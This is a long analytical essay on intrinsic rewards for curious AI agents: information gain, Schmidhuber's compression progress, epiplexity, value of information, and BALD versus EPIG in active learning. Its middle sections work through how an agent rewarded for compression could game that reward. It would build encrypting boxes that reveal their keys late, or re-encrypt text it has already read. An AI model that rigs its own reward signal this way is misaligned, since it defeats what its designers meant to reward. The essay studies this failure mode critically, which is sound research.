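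A more popular answer restricts the value of truth to subjects that matter to us. According to Grimm's *Epistemic Normativity*, Alvin Goldman takes this view after considering questions such as who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics. *Getting it Right* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm, 2013) develops the idea by tying the worth of a true belief to how much we want an answer to the question it addresses. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (Dunn, 2023) compares ranking truths by significance with John Stuart Mill's ranking of higher and lower pleasures. Dunn also mentions the possibility that some truths get in the way of understanding. For example, to see why there was a run on a bank, we arguably have to ignore how many hairs the depositors had on their heads.

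Philip Kitcher's version is the most damaging to information gain as a goal. He argues in *Organizing Inquiry* that inquiry seeks significant truth and that "significance is thoroughly context-dependent". He criticises philosophers for inventing "general measures of content, or explanatory power, or information" and then weighing them against the risk of error. Standards of significance also change as knowledge grows, so a measure chosen in advance may look badly wrong in retrospect. If this is right, no formula that contains only probabilities can pick out the important bits, because somebody has to supply the interests that make them important.

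Grimm imagines carelessly counting the motes of dust on a desk and concluding that there are 18. The belief is unjustified even if nobody cares about the answer, but the restriction makes this hard to explain, because all standards would then derive from valuable truths. Sosa's solution is to treat inquiry as a "critical domain" with its own internal goal. We can judge an assassin's skill without approving of assassination, and a whist player's without thinking whist important. Grimm believes this proposal has difficulties too, but the distinction fits this case well. Information gain can measure how efficiently an agent investigates dust without showing that dust is worth investigating.

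### Whether important truths contain more truth

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, questions the objection itself. Suppose an inquirer can open one of two doors. Behind the first is the distance between two grains of sand, and behind the second is the fact that stars form when clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Most philosophers conclude that the inquirer, who would open the second door, wants something besides truth. Treanor replies that there may be more truth behind that door.

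Anyone would rather learn that Affan has a daughter and a son than only that Affan has a daughter, because the longer sentence contains more truth. The sentence about stars may contain more truth too, though its grammar hides this. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by the mouthful. The objection works only if someone can produce two truths of equal size and unequal value, and Treanor argues that nobody has.

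Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, makes two replies. The first is that veritism is about beliefs, and a person can believe a sentence without believing everything it contains. The second compares all the true beliefs about how many commas are on each page of every book published since 1990, which covers more than 2.2 million books, with the single belief that oxygen is necessary for combustion. Even if the oxygen belief contains several others, the collection about commas is so much larger that no exact measure of size is needed, yet it still seems worth less.

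The example works against anyone who measures truth by counting true beliefs. Treanor rejects counting altogether in *Truth and Epistemic Value*. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about a castle, so the pamphlet must leave out more truth than the encyclopedia does. But each leaves out infinitely many truths, and presumably the same infinite number. The amount of truth therefore can't be the number of truths, and Treanor doesn't try to say what it is instead, which makes the view hard to refute and hard to use. Hu objects that if we can't determine how much truth a proposition contains, we aren't justified in saying that one truth matters more because it contains more.

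Bits are an obvious candidate for the missing measure, but they give the commas far more weight than an important truth. At 200 pages a book and 3 bits a page, Hu's collection holds about 1.3 billion bits. A student who thought it 50% likely that combustion needs oxygen gains 1 bit by learning that it does. Treanor may well be right that important truths contain more truth, but in that case information gain does not measure the amount of truth. Pritchard appeals instead to the character of a good inquirer, who would prefer weighty truths out of concern for truth itself. That is plausible for people, but an agent that maximises information gain has no such character and chooses only by the number of bits.

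### Whether laws yield more bits because they predict more

Defenders of information gain can fairly reply that the student's 1 bit seems to undercount what a law does, because a law can settle thousands of questions at once.

Suppose a table has 10,000 entries, each of them yes or no. The agent thinks there is an even chance that one of about a million rules (2^20) generated the table. Otherwise the entries are arbitrary. The rules are equally likely and differ from each other as much as random tables would. The agent's uncertainty is then

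1 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 10,000 = 5,011 bits

The first term covers whether there is a rule at all, the second covers which rule it is, and the third covers the contents of an arbitrary table. After reading 40 entries, the agent can be almost certain whether the table follows a rule, because 40 arbitrary entries would fit one of the rules by luck only about once in a million times.

| What the agent finds | Information gain (shift in beliefs) | Fall in entropy |
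|---|---|---|
| A rule | 21 bits | 5,011 bits |
| No rule | 41 bits | −4,949 bits |
| Average, before looking | 31 bits | 31 bits |

A law lets the agent remove its uncertainty about all 10,000 entries with 40 readings, which lowers entropy by about 125 bits per reading. If the agent finds no law, its uncertainty rises, because it now knows that it has 9,960 arbitrary entries left to read.

The agent has to decide before it knows whether the table follows a rule, however, and on average both measures give 31 bits. Forty readings of a file already known to be random would give 40 bits. The possibility of a rule makes the table less informative, because the agent learns nothing new from entries that follow from a rule it has already found. Measured by the shift in beliefs, the agent's gain is about twice as large when there is no rule. Afterwards the agent has good reason to stop reading a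 table that follows a rule and to keep reading one that doesn't.

So the wide reach of a law gives this agent no direct reason to look for one. The defence has to rest on costs.

### When a law is worth the effort

Real observations take time and energy, so an information-seeking agent would never pursue certain famous examples of trivia, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach. If a beach has about a trillion grains, the exact count can take about a trillion values, so learning it yields at most 40 bits, and the agent would have to handle every grain to get them. It would learn much more by recording the shape and position of each grain, because each observation would give it new bits.

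Suppose reading the random file takes 1 unit of effort per bit. Identifying one law among a million equally likely candidates yields about 20 bits, so the law provides more information per unit of effort if identifying it takes less than 20 units.

An astronomer's telescope might already be set up, and each reading might use 5 units and have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Each reading can then yield up to 10 bits, so two well-chosen readings could identify the law using 10 units. That is 2 bits per unit, twice the file's rate. If each of the law's 20 bits instead needed its own 50-unit experiment, identifying the law would take 1,000 units and yield 0.02 bits per unit, one-fiftieth of the file's rate.

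Even when the law is easy to learn, the agent spends 10 units of effort on it and the next 1,000 on the file, so 99% of its effort goes to the file. Low effort per bit determines what the agent studies first, but over a long life the agent spends most of its time on whatever is most plentiful.

Laws have one further advantage, and it is the best answer to the argument from arbitrary facts. A law can help the agent build better instruments and so collect everything else faster. Suppose the agent has L units of effort left and can always find random files to read. Studying a law costs C units, yields K bits and speeds up all later reading by a fraction s. The study is worthwhile if

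K + (1 + s) × (L − C) > L

If the expensive law, with K = 20 and C = 1,000, speeds up reading by 1%, studying it is worthwhile when L is more than 99,000. An agent with 100,000 units left studies the law first, while an agent with 50,000 starts reading files immediately. Capability, in the sense of power over the environment, increases s because the agent can act on what it learns. A long-lived and powerful agent may therefore learn a great deal of science, but only to read random files faster, and it stops when further discoveries would no longer speed up the reading.

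Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, favours fast learning and so works against laws that take a long time to learn. Aslanides describes the Shannon and Square agents as maximising a discounted sum, and an information-gain agent can do the same. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each unit of effort, an endless random file is worth only 100 bits in total, and the telescope's 20 bits in 10 units are still worth pursuing. The law that takes 1,000 units to learn no longer is, because by the time its benefits begin, a bit is worth about one 23,000th of a bit today. Even if the law doubled the agent's reading speed forever, the extra bits would be worth only 0.004 bits now, and the agent would give up nearly 100 by not reading in the meantime.

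## The case for rewarding compression, and the puzzles an agent can set itself

Information gain rewards an agent as much per bit for reading random digits as for learning a law. To separate the two, Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) proposes a reward called compression progress. It argues that a curious agent should store everything it observes, keep looking for shorter ways to describe the whole record, and be rewarded for every bit it saves.

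An agent then gets no reward for reading a random file but can get a large one for finding a law. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, which fits into a short piece of code and shortens the record of every falling apple. Einstein's theory shortened the record further because it explained many of the deviations from Newton's predictions.

### Model and residual

A two-part code makes the difference between a law and a memorised fact exact. It splits a description into a model, which states the pattern, and a residual, which lists everything the pattern leaves open:

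total length = length of model + log₂( 1 / p(data | model) )

The last term is the surprisal of the data for someone who knows the model. Herrmann and Schmidhuber trace the idea to the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that makes the total smallest. The table shows this total for a file of 1,000 random bits and for a table of 10,000 yes-or-no entries generated by one of about a million possible rules, leaving out the few bits needed to say which kind of description follows.

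| Data | Description | Model | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random bits | "Fair coin", then every bit | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 random bits | All bits memorised in the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 entries that follow a rule | Every entry listed | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 entries that follow a rule | The rule | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10,000 entries that follow a rule nine times in ten | The rule, then the exceptions | 20 | 4,690 | 4,710 |

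Memorising the random file moves 1,000 bits from the residual to the model and saves none. The rule saves nearly all the bits, and even an unreliable rule saves more than half. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the same pattern when a neural network trains. While the network memorises, each bit of detail added to its weights removes about one bit from the residual. The total falls only when the network finds a regularity that covers many examples.

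### What the agent earns, and when

The agent's compressor is the program that turns its record into a shorter description. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent receives

reward = length of the history under the old compressor − length of the same history under the new one

An agent rewarded for compression progress finds both darkness and static boring, because it can't shorten its record of either. The record from a camera in a dark room is already as short as it can be, while the record of a screen of white noise is long but no compressor can shorten it. The agent also loses interest in patterns that would take more effort to find than others available to it.

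When rewarded for information gain, the agent received about twice as much reward for finding no rule in the table of 10,000 entries as for finding one. An agent rewarded for compression is rewarded only if it finds a rule, because the rule lets it describe the table more briefly.

The saving depends on when the agent finds the rule. An agent that finds it after 40 entries replaces 40 bits with 20 and gets a reward of 20 bits. The remaining 9,960 entries add no reward, because the old compressor already predicts them. An agent that reads all 10,000 entries before it finds the same rule gets 9,980 bits. Taking in data it can't yet compress doesn't reduce the agent's reward, since the formula always compares two compressors on the same history. The agent therefore gets more reward by collecting a long record before it finds the pattern.

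Schmidhuber adds the curiosity reward to whatever reward the task provides, so curiosity is not the agent's only goal. The paper argues that the curiosity reward is useful because short explanations of the past usually reflect some regularity that will help to predict the future, and the proposal depends heavily on how often that is true.

### Whether understanding is compression

Some philosophers have independently connected compression to understanding, which would give us more reason to think the reward tracks something worth having. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a long logic proof word for word to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten even a trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician doesn't remember the proof but can rebuild it from a few rules and a general strategy.

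On Wilkenfeld's account, understanding consists of the logician's ability to do this. One person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. Someone who merely stores facts understands little, because their description is as long as the information it yields.

On Wilkenfeld's account, only useful information counts, and the context determines what is useful. Wilkenfeld notes that being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook is no sign of understanding logic, because nobody assessing a logic student cares about fonts. A commentator suggested that the account relies entirely on usefulness and that compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that understanding must let a person handle new cases, so the ratio of what they can produce to what they have stored must matter too. That seems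 right, but the account then needs both usefulness and compression, and compression progress includes only the second.

Suppose 22 measurements roughly follow a simple curve, with some error in each. A much more complicated curve may fit them so closely that describing it takes fewer bits than describing the simple curve plus 22 corrections. Wilkenfeld also concedes that the complicated curve then gives a better understanding of those 22 points alone, while the simple one gives a better understanding of how they fit into the wider world. An agent whose reward depends on its history so far would face the same choice, and if that history is short, the reward could favour the wrong curve.

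Other philosophers think compression leaves something out. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, keeps compression but adds that the content of understanding has the form of a graph, a network in which the connections matter as well as the length of the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that the things we understand seem more structured and interconnected than the things we merely know. Someone can see that it is raining, for example, without knowing why. Hubert and Malfatti's *Towards Ideal Understanding* lists five conditions for understanding a phenomenon as well as possible (accurate representation, intelligibility, truth, reasonable endorsement and fit), and compression isn't one of them. This doesn't refute Wilkenfeld, who claims only to say when one person understands more than another. But if these accounts are right, an agent could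 save many bits through compression without coming to understand much.

### A secret revealed late

The best-known objection to rewarding compression progress is that an agent can save bits on purpose. Looks (2010) reports it in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* as a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that stretches a random "seed" into a longer string that looks random without the seed.

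Suppose the generator turns a seed of n = 1,000 bits into 2,000 bits. The agent records the 2,000 bits and finds no way to shorten them. Once it looks up the seed, it can replace the string with the seed and the generator's code, which saves about 1,000 bits. A longer seed would save more. Looks remarks that such progress would be "very uninteresting to most people".

Schmidhuber's formula gives a larger saving. The agent has now observed the seed too, so the old compressor needs 3,000 bits for the full history and the new one needs 1,000. The calculations below use Looks's simpler count.

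Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar objection after Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky suggested that an agent with this goal would build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. Suppose the stream is a million zeros and the key has 256 bits. The encrypted stream looks like a million random bits until the key appears, after which the agent can describe all of it in a few hundred bits. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

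Each bit the agent observes adds at most one bit to its description, so over its lifetime it can't save more bits than it has observed. The encrypting box comes within a fraction of a percent of that limit, so no experiment on nature can give much more reward per bit. The box gives the compressing agent about one bit of reward for every bit it reads, which is the rate an information-seeking agent got from the random file.

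The box works because it reveals the key only after an uncompressed record has built up. If the key came first, a compressor that knew the cipher would decode each bit as it arrived and make no progress.

It also exposes a gap in Schmidhuber's justification, because the key is a short explanation of a million past observations but doesn't help the agent predict anything outside the box. The theory also allows an agent to make its own patterns. Schmidhuber describes curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data, and explains the work of composers, painters and comedians by the reward they get from creating such data. People care about the difference between a fugue and a decrypted string of zeros, but the number of bits saved doesn't measure that difference.

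### Whether capability cures the fault

Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on how the agent penalizes a program's running time and on which programs it can find.

An agent that measures a description only by its length gains nothing from learning the seed. Even without the seed, it can write a program that stores the first thousand or so bits of the string, tries the 2^1000 possible seeds until one reproduces them, and prints the rest. This program would take unimaginably long to run, but it is only about 1,000 bits long.

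Next, suppose that running time counts. One measure in Schmidhuber's paper, related to what he calls the speed prior, is

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

so halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. Looks concludes that learning the seed then gains at most about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits in this example, because the cost falls from about n + log₂ n to about n.

That calculation seems to leave out a term. The search takes about n × 2^n steps, so its running time alone adds n + log₂ n bits, or 1,010. The program must also store about 1,000 bits of the string to recognise the right seed. The total is therefore about 2,010 bits, roughly the same as listing the string in full. With the seed, the program is 1,000 bits long and needs perhaps 2,000 steps, which add 11 bits. The gain is about 999 bits, almost as much as for an agent that can't search.

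| Agent | Cost before it learns the seed | Cost afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for running time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Logarithmic charge, by Looks's calculation | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Logarithmic charge, with both terms counted | 2,010 | 1,011 | 999 |
| Too limited to search the seeds | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even this assumes that the agent hasn't already found the seed on its own. The program that contains the seed is short and fast, and the formula counts the work of running a program but not of finding it. An agent with enough time to search would have that program before anyone revealed the seed, so it would gain nothing from the reveal. The ability to search is therefore what protects an agent from the box, whichever formula it uses.

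More computation extends that ability very slowly. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment resembling Rayhawk's with a cellular automaton called Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They hid the first few cells of a 32-cell row and trained a language model to predict the row four steps later. With h cells hidden, the model eventually made the best possible predictions, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tested every possible arrangement of the hidden cells.

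At that rate, each doubling of an agent's computing power lets it search seeds that are one bit longer. Whoever builds the box can offset a millionfold increase in power by adding 20 bits to the seed. A 300-bit seed already has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. More computation therefore mostly means that the seed has to be longer.

Better inference could help more if the agent found a flaw in the generator, but cryptographers believe, based on an unproved conjecture, that some generators have no flaw an efficient method could exploit. More power over the environment makes the problem worse because it lets the agent build the boxes.

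Only unlimited computation removes the problem entirely, but it also removes the reward. An agent whose compressor always finds the shortest description cannot improve, so its old and new compressors give the same length for any history. It would earn nothing from the box or from discovering gravity. As Looks notes, Schmidhuber meant the principle for agents with limited computation, and those agents can earn reward from a secret.

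### Weighting the data by importance

Looks's remedy is to give some data more weight than others. An agent would get no reward for saving bits on a pseudorandom string, but it would get some for saving bits on the contents of books or images of human faces. Looks admits this is less elegant than pure compression progress but thinks it may be more practical. Looks also thinks it fits human curiosity better, since people find faces and relationships interesting before they find any pattern in them.

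The remedy would stop the original box, but the weights need careful design. If the agent earns full credit for compressing text from books, it can encrypt a book it has already read, record the result and then reveal the key. The encrypted copy then compresses to almost nothing, because the agent already has the text. A designer would have to give repeated material no weight and also anticipate other variations of this trick.

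Weighting also requires somebody to supply a list of subjects, whereas the main attraction of Schmidhuber's proposal was that a formula could lead an agent to science and art without one. Wilkenfeld's account includes something similar to this list, since which information is useful depends on the context.

### Whether an agent can create knowledge for itself

In the MIRI interview, Orseau says that an agent can fake ordinary rewards by tampering with its environment, but can't fake knowledge. The agent already knows whatever it would put there, so it would learn nothing from finding it again. This claim would rule out all such boxes if it were true.

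This is correct for an agent that writes down 1,000 bits of its own choosing and reads them back. Under Schmidhuber's rule of storing everything, the agent can't get around this by choosing a key, forgetting it and looking it up later, because the record still contains its choice.

Now suppose the agent builds a machine that takes its seed from a physical source of noise. The agent knows exactly how the machine works but hasn't seen the seed. As with the maze-drawing machine, the agent's reward depends on what its designer decided to measure.

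| Reward | From the 2,000 output bits | From the seed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Information about how the machine works (ideal agent) | 0 | 0 |
| Information about the machine's current state (ideal agent) | 1,000 | 0 |
| Compression progress (agent that can't search the seeds) | 0 | 1,000 |

KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent for random worlds, belongs in the first row if its hypotheses describe only the machine. Orseau's conclusion holds for it, but only because it treats the contents of the box as noise, not because it knows them.

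If the reward also covers the machine's state, an ideal agent gains all 1,000 bits from the output, because almost certainly only one seed could have produced it. The compressing agent can't work out the seed from the output, so it earns its whole reward when the seed is revealed.

An agent may not know the consequences of what it puts into the world, even if it chose all of it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that starts with the rules of chess and improves by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, yet the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. A limited reasoner had to discover this information, which an ideal one would have known from the rules.

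Finzi and colleagues also prove that when a secure pseudorandom generator stretches k random bits into n, the amount that looks random to an observer with limited computing power grows by almost n − k bits. Classical measures such as Shannon entropy show no increase. Orseau's claim therefore applies to an agent that sees every consequence of what it knows, but a real agent can't work out all of them and can be surprised by the output of a program it wrote.

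### Predicting the next breakthrough

Compression progress measures how much an agent has just learned, but to choose what to study, the agent needs to know how much it is about to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected *future* compression progress. They have in mind systems that generate their own training tasks and can't practically train on all of them to see which ones work.

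Their method is to look at how the description of some data shortens as the agent allows itself more complex models. Most of the time, an extra bit in the model removes one bit from the residual and the total stays the same. Now and then the total drops, which marks a breakthrough. Suppose that the last drop came with a model of m bits and the agent has now considered models of up to t bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under two general assumptions about what data the world contains,

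chance of another drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ignoring the correction, the chance is about one in a thousand after 10 bits without progress and one in a million after 20. Neither the number nor the size of earlier breakthroughs matters much in comparison.

The size of the expected breakthrough depends on what one assumes about the data. If the chance of a string depends only on its length, the next drop should save about 2 bits. If random programs produce the data, the next drop should close about half the gap between the current description length and t. With a gap of 100 bits, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, and the expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. A third assumption, which also penalises long running times, makes the expected progress practically zero, because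 any pattern in the data would probably have shown up already.

These "bits without progress" translate into enormous running times through the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that no physical machine could run for most of these times, so they tested the idea with short programs on three simple computing systems.

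| System | What it does | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rewrites strings of letters by fixed rules | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of black and white cells | About 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs a language with very few commands | About 2.3 billion |

The experiments ran each program for up to 100,000 steps and recorded every output that several programs produced at different speeds. For each of these outputs, the shortest known description could be tracked as it shrank with more running time. In all three systems, the average progress still to come dwindled as the time since the last breakthrough grew. The assumption that penalises running time was less pessimistic in the experiments than in the theory. These results support the rule for the outputs of very short programs, which may not resemble what an agent meets elsewhere.

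The rule gives the agent a reason to stop studying a single pseudorandom string, since the agent will make no progress however long it studies. The rule helps much less when the agent is going to receive a key, because the proofs are about doing more computation on data the agent already has, and the key is new data.

By the theory's own scale, the search that makes the box rewarding to a limited agent is also easy. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use a quantity called sophistication, which is the length of the model once the residual contains no further pattern. For the pseudorandom string, a very short model is enough: "an output of this generator for some 1,000-bit seed". The residual then identifies the seed. The string's sophistication is therefore tiny, and its breakthrough comes near the start of the profile, even though finding the seed would take a real computer longer than the age of the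 universe.

An agent that has opened several boxes would have more reason to open another. Each box gave it a breakthrough, the last one very recently, and under the rule the agent should pursue whatever has recently brought it progress.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss the worry that their measure ignores content, and reply that taking content into account amounts to choosing a different prior. An experienced agent might learn that noisy data soon stops yielding progress, while mathematical proofs keep yielding it for a long time. By the same reasoning, it would learn that boxes with keys reliably yield progress. Used this way, content helps the agent predict how many bits it will save but doesn't affect whether those bits are worth saving.

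They also suggest that some things in nature, such as living organisms and the weather, may offer an almost endless series of discoveries, each of which reveals new puzzles. This could keep a compressing agent interested in the real world for a very long time, but it would not give the agent a reason to prefer the real world to the box, which already gives close to the maximum reward for each bit observed.

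### Counting structure instead of savings

Finzi and colleagues' measure deals with the seed more directly. They use a two-part code but allow only models that run within a fixed time limit. Among these, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description on average. The length of that model is the data's "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. It measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The average length of the residual measures how much still looks random to that observer.

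Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity, whatever its length, for any observer limited to efficient computation. Nearly all of the output's information is residual. Revealing the seed shrinks the residual from 2,000 bits to 1,000, but the model is still little more than the generator's code, which is the same for every box. They propose their measure for choosing training data, not as a reward for agents. But an agent rewarded for the growth of its model, instead of for total bits saved, would get a small reward from the first box and almost none from the second.

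Their experiments suggest that epiplexity captures something more valuable than savings alone. They trained language models on chess games written either with the moves before the final position or with the final position first. The second order is harder to predict, because the model has to work out how the pieces got there, and it produced higher epiplexity. Models trained on the second order were equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Across different kinds of data, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random detail.

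An agent could still set itself puzzles that have structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict 48 steps of three cellular automata, each defined by a one-byte rule. The models learned little from Rule 15, which was easy, and almost nothing from Rule 30, which looked random. Rule 54 produced moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and the models kept learning about them as training went on. An agent rewarded for epiplexity would ignore Rule 30 and study Rule 54, which it could simulate with very little computation. Once it had learned all it could from one automaton, it could try another.

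Greater capability again makes the agent outgrow the easier puzzles. In a further test with Rule 54, models with little computing power learned more about the moving shapes as their computing power grew. Past a certain point, a model that applied the rule step by step gave a shorter description, and epiplexity suddenly dropped. An agent with that much computing power would have to move on to a world too large for it to simulate. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure.

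Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures structure "irrespective of its content" and that the structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. Their practical estimate can even count memorised trivia, because it adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's prediction error in bits is above its final level. If a network is trained repeatedly on a phone book of 1,000 random seven-digit numbers until it knows them all, each number takes about 23 bits to specify at first and none at the end, so the estimate is at least 23,000 bits. Using this estimate as a reward would therefore reward an agent for memorising the phone book. The exact definition may avoid this problem, because a short program that stores each number when it first appears compresses the repeated training data just as well.

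## The case for specifying what the information should be about

Information gain, compression progress and epiplexity all measure information without regard to what it is about. Some researchers therefore argue that an agent also needs a learning target, a particular question or quantity that the information should be about. On this view, greater capability cannot provide the target, because better inference helps an agent answer questions but does not determine which ones are worth answering.

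### The value of information

*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a 1966 example from the decision analyst Ronald Howard. If you are as likely to lose all your money on the stock market as to eat whale steak for supper, then news of either event carries the same number of bits.

Howard's alternative was to measure what information is worth to someone with a decision to make. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out before choosing. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, it is

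value of information = Σ p(y) × max E[payoff | a, y] − max E[payoff | a]

where y is the result of the observation, a is an action, and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the average payoff of choosing after seeing the result, and the second is the payoff of choosing without it. The difference can't be negative, because the decision-maker is free to ignore the result, but an observation can still cost more than it is worth.

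Suppose a doctor has two treatments and knows that exactly one of them works. Choosing the right treatment has a value of 100 and choosing the wrong one has a value of 0. If each is equally likely to be right, choosing without a test gives 50 on average. A perfect test raises this to 100, so the test is worth 50, although it yields only 1 bit of information. Reading a file of 1,000 random bits yields 1,000 times as much information, but the doctor's chance of choosing correctly stays at 50%, so reading the file is worth nothing.

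| Observation | Information gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, treatments equally likely to work | 1 bit | 50 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time, same patient | 0.28 bits | 30 |
| The same 80% test, doctor already 90% sure of one treatment | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| File of 1,000 random bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |

The third row shows that even information about the right question can be worthless. An unfavourable result would lower the doctor's confidence in the preferred treatment from 90% to 69%, but that treatment would still be the better choice. Since neither result would change the decision, the test has no value.

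A more capable doctor would estimate the probabilities more accurately and might not need the test. But no improvement in the probabilities would produce the payoffs of 100 and 0, which express somebody's desire for the patient to recover.

### Learning about a model or about its predictions

The same problem occurs in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label for it. A widely used method called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) scores each candidate by its expected information gain about the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions:

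BALD(x) = I(y; θ | x)

Here x is the candidate example, y its unknown label, θ the parameters, and I mutual information. Like the knowledge-seeking agent KL-KSA, an ideal version of BALD ignores known noise.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, argue that most users of machine learning care about predictions, and about parameters only as a means to them. Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), is

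EPIG(x) = average over x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

where x* is a case that the model may have to deal with later and y* is its label. The designer supplies a distribution of such cases, and EPIG measures how much the new label is expected to reveal about the label of a case drawn from it. The idea goes back to the physicist David MacKay, who introduced it in 1992 as "mean marginal information gain", according to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021). That paper also examines a variant that starts from BALD and subtracts any information that would still be missing if the program knew the labels of all the test cases.

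Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a case where the two scores disagree completely. A program learns a curve from noisy measurements and only needs to predict its height between 0 and 1. Under its model, nearby points have similar heights, but the height at one point gives almost no information about the height at a distant one. The table shows what the program would learn from various measurements.

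| Measurements taken | Information about the whole curve | Information about its height at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| One at 1.5 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 bits |
| One at 2.5 | 0.5 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| 100, at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000 | 50 bits | practically 0 |

BALD rates the first three measurements equally and rates the hundred distant ones far higher than a single useful one. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that adding ever more distant measurements makes the information about the curve infinite while the information about the relevant stretch falls to zero. The proof assumes exact Bayesian inference, so weak reasoning does not cause this failure.

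Later work has adopted EPIG for Gaussian processes. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form of the score, which is possible because the fall in uncertainty depends on where the program measures, not on the result.

### Experiments in which BALD chose the wrong data

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested BALD on sorting points on a plane into two classes. The program began with two labelled points from each class and could request more from a pool of 100,000, up to a limit of 50 labels. BALD tended to pick points at the far edges of the plane, where test cases were rare. Over 100 runs it did much worse than random selection, while EPIG handled the large pool well.

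BALD's accuracy also fell as the pool grew, even though every point came from the same distribution, because a larger pool contains more unusual points. An agent with more power over its environment faces a similar problem because it has more things to choose from, and more of them are obscure.

The results were less dramatic on real data. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others on telescope readings, satellite images and recordings of vowels. The gap was largest in a test where the program had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but drew its examples from a pool containing all ten digits in equal numbers. The other eight digits were all labelled "neither", so about 80% of the pool was of little use.

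Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that removing irrelevant examples before running BALD would require judging relevance before the program had learned anything. An unusual example can also share features with the cases that matter, so its label may still be useful.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a related failure in *Mind Your Outliers!*, a larger study of programs that answer questions about pictures. They compared eight active learning methods, including BALD, on four datasets, the largest with 943,000 training questions. None consistently beat random selection. The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer, which made up 25–30% of the data. Some required the model to read a word in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), while others had several correct answers ("What is on the shelf?").

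When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly such questions, the active learning methods became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter helped less, and removing a tenth helped even less.

Bickford Smith and colleagues cite this study as further evidence against BALD, but it only partly supports the case for targets. The questions were closer to noise than to trivia, because the models learned almost nothing from them. Many were worth answering, and a designer might well include them in a target. Some would have been useful to a model that could read, so better inference would have solved part of the problem.

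### Choosing a target simpler than the world

In reinforcement learning, a learning target has to suit an agent that also earns reward while it learns. Lu and colleagues call an agent "curiosity-driven" if it gathers information about its environment indiscriminately. A complex environment can contain an enormous or even infinite number of bits of information, so such an agent may spend its whole life on irrelevant ones. They call this the "curse of curiosity" and illustrate it with the noisy TV. A gallery of random mazes would fit their argument better, because an ideal agent ignores static whose probabilities it already knows.

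One proposal is for the agent to look for information about a simpler learning target. A good target takes few bits to learn, and learning it should leave the agent with little regret, which is the shortfall in total reward compared with the best possible policy.

A test problem in *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) shows the trade-off. An agent faces 250 slot machines, and each pays out 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. Before playing, the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for each machine. Learning all 250 probabilities to the nearest percentage point would take about 1,660 bits, but the agent only needs to know which machine to play.

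| Learning target | Bits needed | Average loss per play once learned |
|---|---|---|
| The best machine | 8.0 | 0 |
| Any machine within 0.02 of the best | 5.5 | 0.008 |
| Any machine within 0.1 of the best | 3.3 | 0.048 |
| Any machine at all | 0 | 0.496 |

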